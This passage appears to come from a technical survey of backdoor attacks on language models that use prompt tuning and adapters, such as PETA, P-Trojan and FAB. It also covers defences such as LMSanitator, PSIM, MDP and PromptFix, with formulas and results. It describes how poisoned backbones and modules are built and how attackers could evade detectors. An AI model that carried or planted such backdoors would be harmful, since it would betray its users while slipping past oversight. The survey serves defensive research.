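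The person who deploys a classifier normally chooses the template, which is a practical obstacle for the attacker. If that person adopts the special template, every input gets the attacker's label and the fault is obvious. Otherwise, an attacker who can only submit text has to write the special question into that text, where the model may not respond to it.

### Planning for the user's training

Hong and Wang poison the backbone, like the attackers in the earlier sections, but anticipate how the user will adapt it. In *PETA* (Hong and Wang, 2023), $\theta$ stands for the backbone's weights and $\delta$ for the few parameters that the user will add and train. The attacker solves

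$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(\theta,\delta^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\delta\mathcal L_{\text{peft}}(\theta,\delta).$$

The inner problem simulates the user's training on clean data, and the outer problem adjusts the backbone so that the trigger works after that training. This is Kurita and colleagues' original problem with the user's training step written out. Solving it exactly would require repeating the simulated training after every change to the backbone, so Hong and Wang alternate between the two problems. They then discard $\delta$ and release only the backbone.

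The PETA experiments used RoBERTa-base with LoRA and with adapters, which are small trainable networks inserted between a model's layers. They did not include soft prompts or prefixes. The table gives the share of triggered texts that received the attacker's label when the attacker knew both the user's dataset and the user's method. The trigger was a biblical writing style.

| User's method and task | Poison in the user's data | Poisoned backbone, no simulation | PETA |
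|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, offensive tweets | 85.95% | 81.58% | 87.24% |
| Adapters, offensive tweets | 78.03% | 84.65% | 96.61% |
| LoRA, AG News | 98.86% | 99.60% | 99.75% |
| Adapters, AG News | 98.82% | 99.77% | 99.91% |

The simulation helped on the tweets, but on AG News the backdoor already worked almost every time without it, as expected if freezing the weights is the main reason a backdoor survives. PETA also worked when it simulated a different training method from the one the user chose. When the user trained LoRA on the tweets, a backbone prepared for adapters reached 96.28%, compared with 87.24% for one prepared for LoRA. When the attacker used news articles and the user sorted tweets by topic, PETA reached 100%, compared with 86.67% without the simulation. The attacker knew the user's task in every test.

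The formula allows $\delta$ to be a soft prompt, and *BADBONE* did something similar for image classifiers. But ordinary word triggers already survive prompt tuning almost intact, so if PETA helped with soft prompts, it would probably be with sentence-structure triggers.

In *A Gradient Control Method for Backdoor Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2023), the attacker poisons an add-on module, which the user downloads and retrains with a clean, frozen backbone. PPT and BadPrompt assume that the victim uses the poisoned prompt or model as it is. Here the user's training directly updates the poisoned parameters, which makes forgetting of the backdoor a serious problem for the attacker.

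Gu and colleagues looked for its cause in how the backdoor enters the module. The backdoor's gradients were largest in the output layer, which the user's training changes easily, and they often pointed in a different direction from the gradients of the clean task. Their remedy is to shift the backdoor's gradients towards the lower layers and remove some of the conflict. To remove a conflict, they subtract from each gradient the part that lies along the other:

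$$\hat g_p=g_p-\frac{g_p\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c ,$$

and likewise for $\hat g_c$. For example, let the clean gradient be $g_c=(1,0)$ and the backdoor's $g_p=(-1,1)$. Their plain sum is $(0,1)$, which makes no progress on the clean task. After the correction, they become $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0,1)$, and their sum, $(0.5,1.5)$, improves both tasks.

The experiments used BERT with either sequential adapters, placed after each layer, or parallel adapters, placed alongside it. Each cell compares ordinary poisoning with gradient control after the user has retrained the module.

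| Attacker's data → user's data | Sequential adapter | Parallel adapter |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → IMDb | 68.2% → 73.7% | 64.5% → 75.6% |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 87.1% → 99.4% | 73.5% → 98.4% |
| Enron → Lingspam | 87.5% → 90.9% | 70.2% → 93.7% |
| Lingspam → Enron | 22.6% → 51.1% | 10.3% → 16.6% |

The last row shows that a user who retrains a poisoned module for long enough can remove most of the backdoor. Five passes over Enron make about 3,900 updates, compared with 400 for Lingspam, because Enron has almost ten times as many training emails. Gradient control is also poorly suited to prompt tuning, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, because a soft prompt exists only at the input and has no layers to spread the backdoor across.

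### Attacks of 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks are mostly designed to survive training that changes the model's weights. Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, start from the same relation between gradients that Kurita and colleagues described, but change the trigger instead of the training. Their attack, P-Trojan, searches for trigger words whose backdoor gradient points the same way as the clean task's gradient, so training on clean data should strengthen the backdoor.

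In one comparison on SST-2, an ordinary trigger had a gradient similarity of 0.20, and its success rate fell from 100% to 70% after clean fine-tuning. P-Trojan's trigger had a similarity of 0.60 and stayed at 100%. In tests on Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 3 models, Cui and colleagues report that more than 99% of the backdoor's effect persisted through successive rounds of training. The ordinary trigger's decline is hard to explain by similarity alone, because even 0.20 is positive and should have helped the backdoor a little. But they measure similarity at the final layer's outputs, and gradients that align there may still conflict in the weights.

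P-Trojan's tests covered full fine-tuning, fine-tuning mixed with old data, and fine-tuning with some weights frozen, but not soft prompts. The main threat P-Trojan guards against is overwritten weights, which do not occur when the backbone is fully frozen.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, took planning for the user's training further. Their attack, FAB, uses no trigger in the input. The released model behaves normally, and the user's own fine-tuning activates the harmful behaviour. The attacker minimizes

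$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta,\theta_r)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big)+\lambda_3\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\varepsilon).$$

The first term keeps the released model's answers close to those of a reference model $\theta_r$. The second simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning and trains the model to produce the harmful behaviour afterwards. The third trains it to produce that behaviour after random changes $\varepsilon$ to the weights, so that the attack doesn't depend on one particular training method.

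One FAB model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, complied with 3.1% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it complied with 94.7%, compared with 24.2% for the normal model after the same training. A version that inserts advertisements was less reliable. With Phi-2, the advertised phrase appeared in 65.3% of answers after training on mathematics but in only 0.6% after training on general instructions. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the attack weakens sharply when the user's task conflicts with the planted behaviour, and that the attack was tested only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

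Most of the training variants that Gloaguen and colleagues tried, including low-rank adapters, activated the behaviour. Prompt tuning might not, because it leaves the attacker's $\theta$ unchanged. If so, freezing the backbone would protect the user from FAB, the opposite of its effect with an ordinary inherited backdoor. But a soft prompt can still change the model's internal vectors substantially, and that might be enough to activate the behaviour.

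### Throwing away a prompt or a backbone

A user who loads a poisoned prompt on a clean backbone can remove the backdoor by deleting the prompt, because the trigger's effect depends on the prompt's vectors and the backbone never changed. Training a replacement from random vectors on clean data also works, and the user doesn't need to know whether the original was poisoned.

Deleting the prompt does not remove a backdoor in the backbone, because the next prompt will run on the same weights. Both Zhao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues found that triggers usually still worked after users had trained their own prompts. Wei and colleagues add that people often use one frozen backbone for many tasks, so a single poisoned download can compromise several systems. A poisoned prompt, by contrast, affects only the systems that load it.

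| Attack | Where the poison is | What the victim does | What the victim must replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPT, PoisonPrompt | Prompt | Loads a downloaded prompt | Prompt |
| Gu and colleagues | Add-on module | Downloads a module and retrains it | Module |
| BadPrompt | Prompt and backbone | Uses a model that a service trained | Both |
| ProAttack | Model weights | Uses a model trained on poisoned data | Model, and the data if they are to be reused |
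| PETA | Backbone | Adds and trains new parameters | Backbone |

With BadPrompt, a customer who keeps the returned backbone and trains a new prompt may keep part of the backdoor. Retraining can weaken it, and BadPrompt did much worse than NOTABLE after users retrained the model on clean data. However, only replacing the backbone with a fresh copy of the original is certain to remove the backdoor.

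Wei and colleagues doubt that poisoned prompts are a realistic threat, because prompt tuning is meant to let people with limited resources adapt large models, and these people can easily train a prompt themselves. They also object that PPT and BadPrompt require the attacker to have the user's dataset or a similar one, which is impractical when the data are private.

The objection is convincing for users who have labelled data and a graphics card, but weaker for those who have neither. Cai and colleagues expect people who lack the expertise or money for training to turn to third-party services. Yao and colleagues point to marketplaces where prompt engineers sell their work, and to proposals for "Prompt-as-a-Service", in which engineers license prompts to companies that run language models. These examples show that people can get prompts from strangers, but not how many load soft prompts that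 way. A soft prompt also has to match the backbone it was trained on, which limits its market.

LoRA adapters are a more plausible way to spread backdoors today than prompts. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes how people can share malicious adapters and merge them with harmless ones without further training, keeping both the useful skill and the backdoor. A separate adapter is as easy to delete as a prompt, but if someone merges it into the backbone's weights and uploads the result, the next user inherits a poisoned backbone.

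## Detecting triggers while the model stays frozen

A user who cannot replace a suspicious backbone can still monitor it for signs of a trigger, and freezing the weights makes this easier. The backbone's output for a trigger is nearly the same in every text and barely changes while the user trains a prompt. A defender can therefore study the backbone once and use the findings in every task that runs on it.

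### Searching for target vectors

Searching for a backdoor's trigger is hard in text because words are discrete, so an optimizer cannot move gradually from one candidate to the next as it can with the pixels of an image. Wei and colleagues tested PICCOLO, an established trigger-search method, on 12 kinds of model that they had poisoned with six POR triggers each, and it found none of the triggers. Their own defence, LMSanitator, searches for the target vectors instead. In 20 attempts per model, it found at least one target vector in each of the 12.

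The defender needs the model's weights and about 2,000 clean sentences, but no labels and no knowledge of the attack. Two frozen copies of the backbone read the same sentences. In one copy, the defender inserts seven trainable vectors at a random position among the word embeddings. They work like a soft prompt, except that the defender trains them to act as a trigger, using two losses:

$$\mathcal L_D=-\,\mathbb E\,\mathrm{MSE}(F_{\text{tar}},F_{\text{aux}}),\qquad \mathcal L_{div}=-\,\mathrm{Entropy}\big([F_{\text{tar}}^{x}:x\in\mathcal B]^{\top}\big).$$

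$F_{\text{tar}}$ is the output with the inserted vectors, $F_{\text{aux}}$ is the output without them, and $\mathcal B$ is a batch of 32 sentences. Minimizing the distance loss $\mathcal L_D$ pushes the two outputs apart. Minimizing the diversity loss $\mathcal L_{div}$ makes the outputs for different sentences more alike. The diversity loss uses the entropy of the 32 values in each output dimension, which is highest when the values are all equal. The maximum is $\ln 32$, or about 3.466, and by default LMSanitator rejects anything below 3.446, so the outputs have to be almost the same for every sentence.

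A single attempt often finds nothing. On RoBERTa-large models with one target vector, the basic search converged only about once in 20 attempts. LMSanitator therefore restarts many times, each time from the embeddings of different words. The loss is flat almost everywhere, so each attempt begins with a high learning rate and cuts it to 1% of its initial value when it reaches a steep slope. A third loss steers the search away from vectors it has already found. On BERT-base, 1,000 restarts without this loss found only two different vectors, while 53 restarts with it were enough to find three.

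LMSanitator discards two kinds of false positives. In the first, the inserted vectors have values outside the range of real word embeddings, so no text could produce the same effect. In the second, the outputs move far from normal but not to a common point, which also happens in clean models. If any results remain after 30 restarts, the defender treats the model as poisoned.

### Comparing signs and removing words

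The safest response is to discard the model. A user who wants to keep it can run a longer search, of about 1,000 restarts, and compare the model's outputs with the resulting list of vectors during use. Triggered outputs reproduce only the signs of a target vector $v$, so LMSanitator counts matching signs:

$$N_{\text{match}}=\sum_{n=1}^{d}\mathbf 1\big[\mathrm{sign}(F_n)=\mathrm{sign}(v_n)\big].$$

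It flags the input if more than 80% of the $d$ dimensions match, which for RoBERTa-large means at least 820 of 1,024. It then deletes each word in turn, followed by each pair of neighbouring words, and so on, until 80% or fewer of the dimensions match. In "No reason to cf watch it", the fourth deletion removes "cf", and the model classifies the review without it. Clean text needs only the sign check, which added between 7% and 20% to the running time of the four models that Wei and colleagues timed.

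The LMSanitator paper calculates that if the signs of a clean output were random, the chance of a false alarm would be about $10^{-66}$ in a model with 768 dimensions. This number shouldn't be taken literally, because it assumes the dimensions are independent, which is unlikely in a trained network. The accuracy measurements are more convincing. LMSanitator changed clean accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points in four test cases.

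### What LMSanitator found and missed

Wei and colleagues tested the first stage on 480 clean and 480 poisoned models, and it classified 92.8% correctly. It wrongly flagged 29 of the clean models as poisoned and missed 40 of the poisoned ones. RoBERTa-large accounted for 27 of the misses.

Even so, a warning would not prove much on a hub where most models are clean. If one download in a hundred were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, only about 13% of the warnings would be correct.

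The longer search found 239 of the 252 target vectors planted in 42 models, and 11 of the 12 in two poisoned models that the NeuBA team uploaded to Hugging Face. The next table shows how well the defence worked during use. The results are averaged over the same six classification tasks and four backbones as before, and any error again counts as a successful attack.

| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with LMSanitator | Highest remaining ASR |
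|---|---|---|---|
| BToP, P-tuning | 97.6% | 1.3% | 26.7% |
| POR, P-tuning v2 | 81.7% | 2.5% | 23.6% |
| NeuBA, P-tuning v2 | 72.0% | 8.7% | 37.1% |

The remaining rate was below 1% in 40 of the 72 combinations and below 5% in 50. Only three of the 40 involved NeuBA. Wei and colleagues suspect that NeuBA also maps some clean sentences to a target vector, so that adding a trigger to them produces an output that isn't on the defender's list.

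These results assume a complete list of target vectors, because Wei and colleagues added by hand any that the search had missed. They argue that this is fair because an attacker would not know which vectors the defender had found. But under their threat model, the attacker can send test messages, which would reveal a trigger that still works. If the list lacked even one vector, the attack could succeed about as often as that vector's trigger does on its own.

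LMSanitator also performed poorly on one task that involved finding names in text. On the OntoNotes dataset, a trigger still reduced BERT-large's F1 score by 61.5 points with the defence running, compared with 85.6 points without it. On the smaller CoNLL04 dataset, the defence eliminated the loss in three of four models.

### Attackers who prepare for the search

LMSanitator relies on the trigger moving the output a long way, and to the same place for every text. Wei and colleagues tested two attacks that try to break these assumptions. One adds a scattering loss, which spreads out the outputs for texts with the same trigger, and the other adds a closeness loss, which keeps triggered outputs near clean ones. The table gives results for POR on RoBERTa-base, with AG News as the user's task. The intended-label column shows how often a trigger produced the label the attacker expected.

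| Attacker's extra loss | Any error | Intended label | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, weight 5 | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| Scattering, weight 6 | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| Scattering, weight 7 | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| Closeness, weight 0.3 | 83% | 54% | 87% |
| Closeness, weight 0.5 | 27% | 11% | 40% |

Hiding the backdoor weakens it, as expected, since the same target vector controls the classifier and reveals the attack. But at a scattering weight of 6, half the models escaped detection, and at least one trigger still caused an error on 78% of texts. That might be enough for an attacker who only wants the classifier to fail, though not for one trying to get spam past a filter. The attacker can also test models with the published defence and release only one that passes.

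Planting fewer triggers was less effective at evading detection. With a single target vector, LMSanitator still detected at least 97% of the models on three of the four backbones, and 77% to 80% on RoBERTa-large. Using common words as triggers didn't help the attacker either.

All these attacks used words or short phrases as triggers. If the trigger were a sentence structure, the search might still find its target vector, but deleting a few words would not reliably remove the structure, so the user would probably have to reject the text.

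### Training a detector on random labels

Zhao, Gan and colleagues designed the Poisoned Sample Identification Module (PSIM), a defence against task-specific backdoors that looks for unusual confidence instead of a target vector. The user trains two models from the same backbone. One learns the task as usual, and the other, typically trained with P-tuning, learns from the same texts with randomly reassigned labels.

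Random labels contain no information about the text. With two equally common labels, a model that gives the first one probability $p$ has an expected loss of

$$-\tfrac12\log p-\tfrac12\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=0.5$. Training therefore pushes the second model's confidence on clean texts towards 50%. A rare trigger's connection to the attacker's label should survive this training, so a triggered text should still get a confidence close to 100%. PSIM rejects any text on which the second model's confidence exceeds a threshold of 0.7 or 0.75. The first model classifies the rest.

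The next table gives results for users who prompt-tuned on SST-2 after the attacker poisoned the backbone using IMDb. It also includes ONION, the filter that removes odd words.

| Backbone and trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, ONION | ASR, PSIM | Clean accuracy lost with PSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 98.8% | 23.5% | 7.8% | 2.0 points |
| BERT, sentence | 99.8% | 93.5% | 17.7% | 6.1 points |
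| BERT, structure | 91.3% | 91.5% | 42.8% | 5.4 points |
| RoBERTa, word | 100% | 21.2% | 0% | 0.1 points |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 97.8% | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.0 points |
| RoBERTa, structure | 80.6% | 78.1% | 10.9% | 0.7 points |
| LLaMA, word | 100% | 25.7% | 0% | 1.1 points |
| LLaMA, sentence | 100% | 95.5% | 0% | 1.5 points |
| LLaMA, structure | 95.1% | 89.9% | 50.2% | 1.4 points |

PSIM works very well against rare words and fixed sentences in RoBERTa and LLaMA, but half the attacks with a structural trigger in LLaMA still succeed. On CR, the product review dataset, the success rate was even higher, at 60.7%. The user's own reviews probably include the trigger's structure, so training on random labels also lowers the model's confidence on triggered texts, often below the threshold.

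The loss of accuracy presumably comes from clean texts that PSIM rejects. It was largest on BERT, where stopping most of the sentence attacks lowered accuracy by about 6 points. On a BERT model with no backdoor, PSIM lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, depending on how the user had adapted the model.

A frozen backbone may matter less for PSIM than this explanation suggests. In a test with BERT and the rare word, Zhao and colleagues also trained the detector by full fine-tuning. This reduced the attack's success rate against a prompt-tuned classifier to 2.6%, compared with 7.8% for a detector trained with P-tuning and 27.0% for one trained with P-tuning v2. Clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower than with the P-tuning detector. The connection between the rare word and its label evidently remained after all the weights were retrained on random labels.

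An attacker who knew about PSIM could train the trigger to produce only moderate confidence. In a two-class task, 65% confidence is enough to decide the answer but too low to set off the detector. The user's training might remove such a backdoor more easily, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. They also chose the threshold by hand and list this as a limitation.

### Why odd-word filters miss whole sentences

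ONION deletes each word in turn and uses a separate language model to measure how much more natural the text becomes. A stray "mn" stands out because removing it makes a large difference. In "I watched this 3D movie", every word fits its neighbours, so deleting any one of them helps little and may make the text less natural. ONION therefore finds no suspicious word to remove, and even if it removes one of these words by chance, the rest of the sentence may still activate the backdoor. ONION misses structural triggers for the same reason.

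An attacker can weaken the filter's assumption without much skill by choosing a trigger that reads naturally. A stricter filter would catch more triggers but also delete more ordinary words. Even at the setting used here, ONION lowered the rare-word LLaMA model's clean accuracy by 6.7 points.

Rewriting the whole text removes more sentence triggers but also reduces clean accuracy more. Zhao and colleagues tested a filter that paraphrases every input into a fixed sentence structure. On LLaMA, it cut the sentence trigger's success rate from 100% to 34.0% and clean accuracy from 92.2% to 80.1%.

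### Hiding one word at a time

*Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (Xi et al., 2023) introduces MDP (masking-differential prompting), a defense for users with only a few examples. MDP replaces random words with a blank and checks how much the model's answer changes. The answer to a text containing a trigger should depend almost entirely on the trigger, so it changes sharply only when the trigger is hidden.

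MDP doesn't just compare the predicted classes. It runs the user's training examples through the model and stores the full probability distribution over words at the blank for each. These distributions, $a_1,\dots,a_m$, serve as reference points, or anchors. For a new text with the distribution $k$, MDP computes the distances

$$d(x)=\big[D_{KL}(k\,\|\,a_1),\dots,D_{KL}(k\,\|\,a_m)\big].$$

It then hides a word, computes the distances again and checks whether the anchors are still in the same order from nearest to farthest.

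For example, suppose the trigger "cf" makes the model classify a positive review as negative. The negative anchors are then the nearest, and they stay nearest when MDP hides an ordinary word. When MDP hides "cf", the model classifies the review as positive again, and the positive anchors become the nearest. MDP rejects the text if the order of the anchors varies too much depending on which word is hidden.

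Xi and colleagues tested five attacks on five datasets, using RoBERTa-large and 16 examples per class. MDP missed 5.0% of triggered texts on average and 10.9% at worst, while wrongly rejecting about 5% of clean texts. ONION missed between 4.1% and 80.6%. They report that MDP had the lowest miss rate in every case, but in their results ONION's was lower in three of the 25 combinations of attack and dataset.

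When Xi and colleagues dropped the anchors and measured only how much the model's confidence varied, MDP's miss rate for one attack on SST-2 rose from 4.8% to 55.5%. MDP was also weaker with prompts made of real words than with trainable vectors, missing up to 37.9% of triggered texts. The method has an optional step that makes clean texts insensitive to masking, and they think trainable vectors leave more room to do this.

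It isn't clear whether the backbone was frozen in these tests. The paper's definition of few-shot learning leaves the weights unchanged, but its results section refers to prompt-based fine-tuning. MDP needs only the model's predictions at the blank, so in principle it can work with either a frozen or a fine-tuned backbone.

Xi and colleagues also prove that, under simple assumptions, an attacker has to choose between a strong trigger and a hidden one. Suppose a text has $n$ words and exactly one of them is the trigger. Hiding it changes MDP's measurement by $\Delta$, and hiding any other word changes nothing. The standard deviation over all $n$ choices is

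$$\Delta\,\frac{\sqrt{n-1}}{n},$$

and the attack escapes only if this is no higher than the detection threshold. The formula also shows a weakness. For the same $\Delta$, the standard deviation is $0.24\Delta$ in a text of 17 words but only $0.10\Delta$ in one of 101. The texts in the experiments averaged between 10 and 24 words, so MDP may do worse on long emails.

An attacker could also repeat the trigger, so that hiding one copy leaves another in place. A longer trigger wouldn't necessarily help. MDP missed only 3.0% to 10.9% of texts with a sentence trigger, perhaps because hiding part of the sentence was enough to disable it. Hiding single words would probably work less well against a trigger based on sentence structure, which none of the five attacks used.

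### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

In *Patronus*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues argue that LMSanitator's stored vectors stop matching once the user fine-tunes the whole model. The trigger words stay the same, so Patronus searches for those instead. It looks for several triggers at once, favouring words that shift the outputs for clean texts far from normal and towards a single point, away from the other candidates' points. Searching this way is easier than looking for one trigger without such clues. Across 15 models, Patronus detected at least 98.3% of the backdoors.

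The objection matters little when the backbone is frozen, but a list of trigger words is still useful in that case because the user can check incoming text against it without comparing output vectors. When Patronus searches for multi-token triggers, it draws candidates from a vocabulary of 7,000 words, so an attacker might evade it by choosing a word outside that vocabulary.

*Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) describes a method that also checks text during use and requires no retraining. It scores each token by combining the attention the token receives with the gradient, which measures the token's influence on the answer. This should suit a frozen model if the trigger's influence is concentrated in a few tokens, but an attacker could try to spread that influence more evenly.

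Generative models need a different search because the attacker's target may be a whole passage. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how optimizing the trigger and the target together oscillates. BAIT, an earlier method that the paper discusses, avoids searching for the trigger, much as LMSanitator does. It adds each word piece in the vocabulary to a set of clean prompts and lets the model continue. If the piece begins the attacker's target, a poisoned model should produce the same passage every time, even without the trigger. This works only if the target is a fixed passage, so an attacker could evade it with a backdoor that makes the model agree with whatever the user suggests.

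Searching for triggers in large models remains unreliable. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of roughly 800 poisoned models, in which the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for but has no clean model for comparison. Gradient-based searches failed to recover the planted triggers. A simpler method, which tries tokens and ranks them by how often they produce the behaviour, succeeded wherever the backdoor was effective, but no method reliably found every backdoor.

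Other detectors learn from examples of clean and poisoned models. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes TABDet ("task-agnostic backdoor detector"), a single detector for models trained on different language tasks. "Task-agnostic" describes the detector and does not imply that the backdoor is task-agnostic too.

*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) inspects downloaded add-on modules such as LoRA. A LoRA module changes a weight matrix by $\Delta W=BA$, the product of two small matrices. For each attention head, Z-PEFT summarizes the singular values of this change, which measure how concentrated it is in a few directions. A simple classifier then estimates whether the module is poisoned, without running the model or looking for a trigger.

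Pitzalis and colleagues trained the classifier on three attacks and tested it on a fourth, using Llama-2-7B modules for AG News. They measured the probability that a poisoned module scores higher than a clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was between 0.91 and 0.99, depending on which attack they left out. It fell to 0.64 for an attack in a different style, and to 0.26 when they left out AdaLoRA, a variant that distributes its capacity differently. With AdaLoRA left out, the classifier usually scored clean modules higher. They did not test attackers who try to imitate the singular values of clean modules.

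Z-PEFT doesn't address an inherited backdoor, because it doesn't examine the backbone. If the poison came from a merged LoRA module, a user could recover the change by subtracting the original weights, but anyone who has those weights can use them instead.

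## Training that suppresses the trigger

Some defences train the user's prompt, or other added weights, so that the model gives the right answer even when the text contains the trigger. Unlike detectors, which reject a triggered text or cut words out of it, these defences leave the text unchanged.

Ordinary clean training isn't designed to suppress the trigger, because its loss is computed only on examples without it. Training would also push the prompt towards suppressing the trigger if the data included a review containing the trigger and labelled correctly, but a user who doesn't know the trigger has no such review to add.

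### A prompt trained against a simulated trigger

*PromptFix* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) trains a substitute for the trigger. Earlier removal methods reconstruct the trigger's words, then fine-tune the model on texts that contain them, but the reconstructions are often poor. For one model whose trigger was "tale", the leading method, DBS, returned ten word pieces that included "necklace", "terminology" and "securities".

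PromptFix leaves the whole model frozen and puts two sets of ten soft tokens in front of the text. One set, $t$, learns to act as a trigger, and the other, $p$, learns to cancel it. With $y$ for the correct label, $y_t$ for the attacker's label and $\phi$ for the backbone's output at the start token, the objective is

$$\min_p\;\mathbb E\Big[w_p\,\mathcal L\big(f(p\oplus x),y\big)+w_c\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(\phi(p\oplus x),\phi(x)\big)-\min_t\mathcal L\big(f(p\oplus t\oplus x),y_t\big)\Big].$$

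The inner problem looks for the strongest trigger that still works against the current prompt. The outer problem changes the prompt so that even this trigger fails. Meanwhile, the first term keeps the answers to clean texts correct, and the second keeps the backbone's output for them close to what it was without the prompt. The second term needs no labels, so the user can add unrelated text such as Wikipedia articles. It also needs no clean model, because the poisoned model itself provides the reference. (The paper's final formula has a plus sign before the last term, which would train the prompt to help the trigger, but its first version has the minus.)

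In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two problems for 25 rounds:

1. It holds $p$ fixed and trains $t$ for 100 steps to produce the attacker's label.
2. It holds $t$ fixed and trains $p$ for 100 steps to restore the correct label.

Each trigger vector is a weighted average of the vocabulary's word embeddings, which keeps it fairly close to something an attacker could type. The prompt's vectors don't have to be averages of word embeddings.

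The second step trains the model towards the correct label, whereas the formula only pushes the answer away from $y_t$. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that this difference matters when there are more than two classes. Suppose a poisoned classifier gives a triggered article about technology a probability of 0.97 for sports, 0.02 for business, 0.006 for world news and 0.004 for technology. A training step against "sports" raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so "business" gains five times as much as "technology". The trigger may then produce a new wrong label, an effect known as trigger shifting, which training towards the correct label avoids.

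The user usually doesn't know the attacker's label either, so PromptFix tries each label and records how often the simulated trigger succeeds during training. It picks the label whose average success rate minus standard deviation is highest, on the theory that a real backdoor gives stronger and steadier results than an accidental weakness. A task with 14 classes would need 14 runs.

### PromptFix with very few examples

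The main test used 100 poisoned DistilBERT models from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. The models classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The version with a loss limit stops training the prompt on a simulated triggered text once the loss on that text is within 0.1 of the original model's loss on the clean text. This version also had access to some unlabelled text.

| Training examples | Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
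|---|---|---|---|
| None | No defence | 88.4% | 91.1% |
| 2 | DBS | 64.1% | 12.3% |
| 2 | PromptFix | 75.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | PromptFix with loss limit | 73.4% | 12.9% |
| 4 | DBS | 71.2% | 10.6% |
| 4 | PromptFix | 75.2% | 10.6% |
| 4 | PromptFix with loss limit | 75.2% | 10.0% |

PromptFix keeps more accuracy than DBS, but losing 13 points is still severe on a two-class task. With four examples, the model misclassifies about 25% of clean reviews, yet the trigger produces the attacker's label on only about 10% of the reviews where that label would be wrong. If the classes are equally common, the model must be misclassifying around 40% of the clean reviews that belong to the attacker's class. Part of the protection therefore seems to come from the prompt crudely pushing all reviews away from that label, much like the constant push in the earlier prefix example.

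These models are also an imperfect test for inherited backdoors, because the poison is in the classification head rather than the language model. Zhang and colleagues ran a second test on BERT models for SST-2, using five attacks that plant the backdoor in different ways. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Attack | No defence | DBS | PromptFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWP (poison spread over the layers) | 91.3% / 99.8% | 78.2% / 45.2% | 90.2% / 21.6% |
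| NeuBA | 92.0% / 60.8% | 81.9% / 27.1% | 91.4% / 10.3% |
| EP (poison only in the trigger's embedding) | 90.6% / 100% | 73.0% / 12.6% | 90.4% / 12.9% |
| TrojanLM (natural-looking sentences) | 91.0% / 87.7% | 87.7% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 34.9% |
| SynBkd (sentence structure) | 90.5% / 90.8% | 81.3% / 62.5% | 89.1% / 55.9% |

The accuracy is much better here, at least for the first three attacks. More than half the attacks with a structural trigger still succeed.

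PromptFix also worked when the user's data came from a different domain than the attacker's. When the user had IMDb reviews but the attacker had used Amazon reviews, PromptFix reached 72.8% accuracy and a 16.7% attack success rate with two examples, compared with 67.1% and 18.8% for DBS. With eight examples, DBS was more accurate (79.6% against 77.9%), but PromptFix had a lower attack success rate (4.9% against 8.4%). On BoolQ, PromptFix cut the success rate of an LWP attack on RoBERTa from 99.8% to 29.7%, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 72.5%.

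All these models were finished classifiers. An inherited backdoor like BToP has no fixed label until the user trains a prompt, so Zhang and colleagues suggest training the task prompt and the repairing prompt together. They give a formula for this but report no results.

### Whether a simulated trigger can stand in for the real one

In principle, defeating the strongest simulated trigger should also defeat the real one. If the search covers every possible trigger and finds the best, no real trigger can have a lower average loss for the attacker's label. In practice, this can fail in several ways.

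The search may not be able to represent the real trigger. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models whose triggers were at least six tokens long. The remaining attack success rate was 14.3% with ten simulated trigger tokens and 70.0% with one. A trigger that is a sentence structure is even harder to imitate with a few tokens at the front. Zhang and colleagues argue that soft tokens can at least imitate a trigger in another position, because the model adds position information to the embeddings. This is true of unrestricted vectors, but PromptFix's trigger vectors are averages of word embeddings, which may not contain the right position information.

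Even a perfect search for triggers would bound only the average loss. Suppose the strongest simulated trigger gives the attacker's label a probability of 10% on every text, for an average loss of 2.30. A real trigger that gives that label a probability of 99% on half the texts and 1% on the other half has an average loss of 2.31. The real trigger is weaker by PromptFix's measure, but it succeeds on half the texts. Two or four training examples can't rule out such a trigger.

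PromptFix failed most clearly against SOS, an attack that trains the model to ignore incomplete versions of the trigger. After PromptFix, the attack still succeeded 72.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think that SOS prevents PromptFix from removing the backdoor gradually. Voting among the predictions for five copies of each text, with ten tokens hidden in each copy, reduced the success rate to 31.2% without lowering accuracy.

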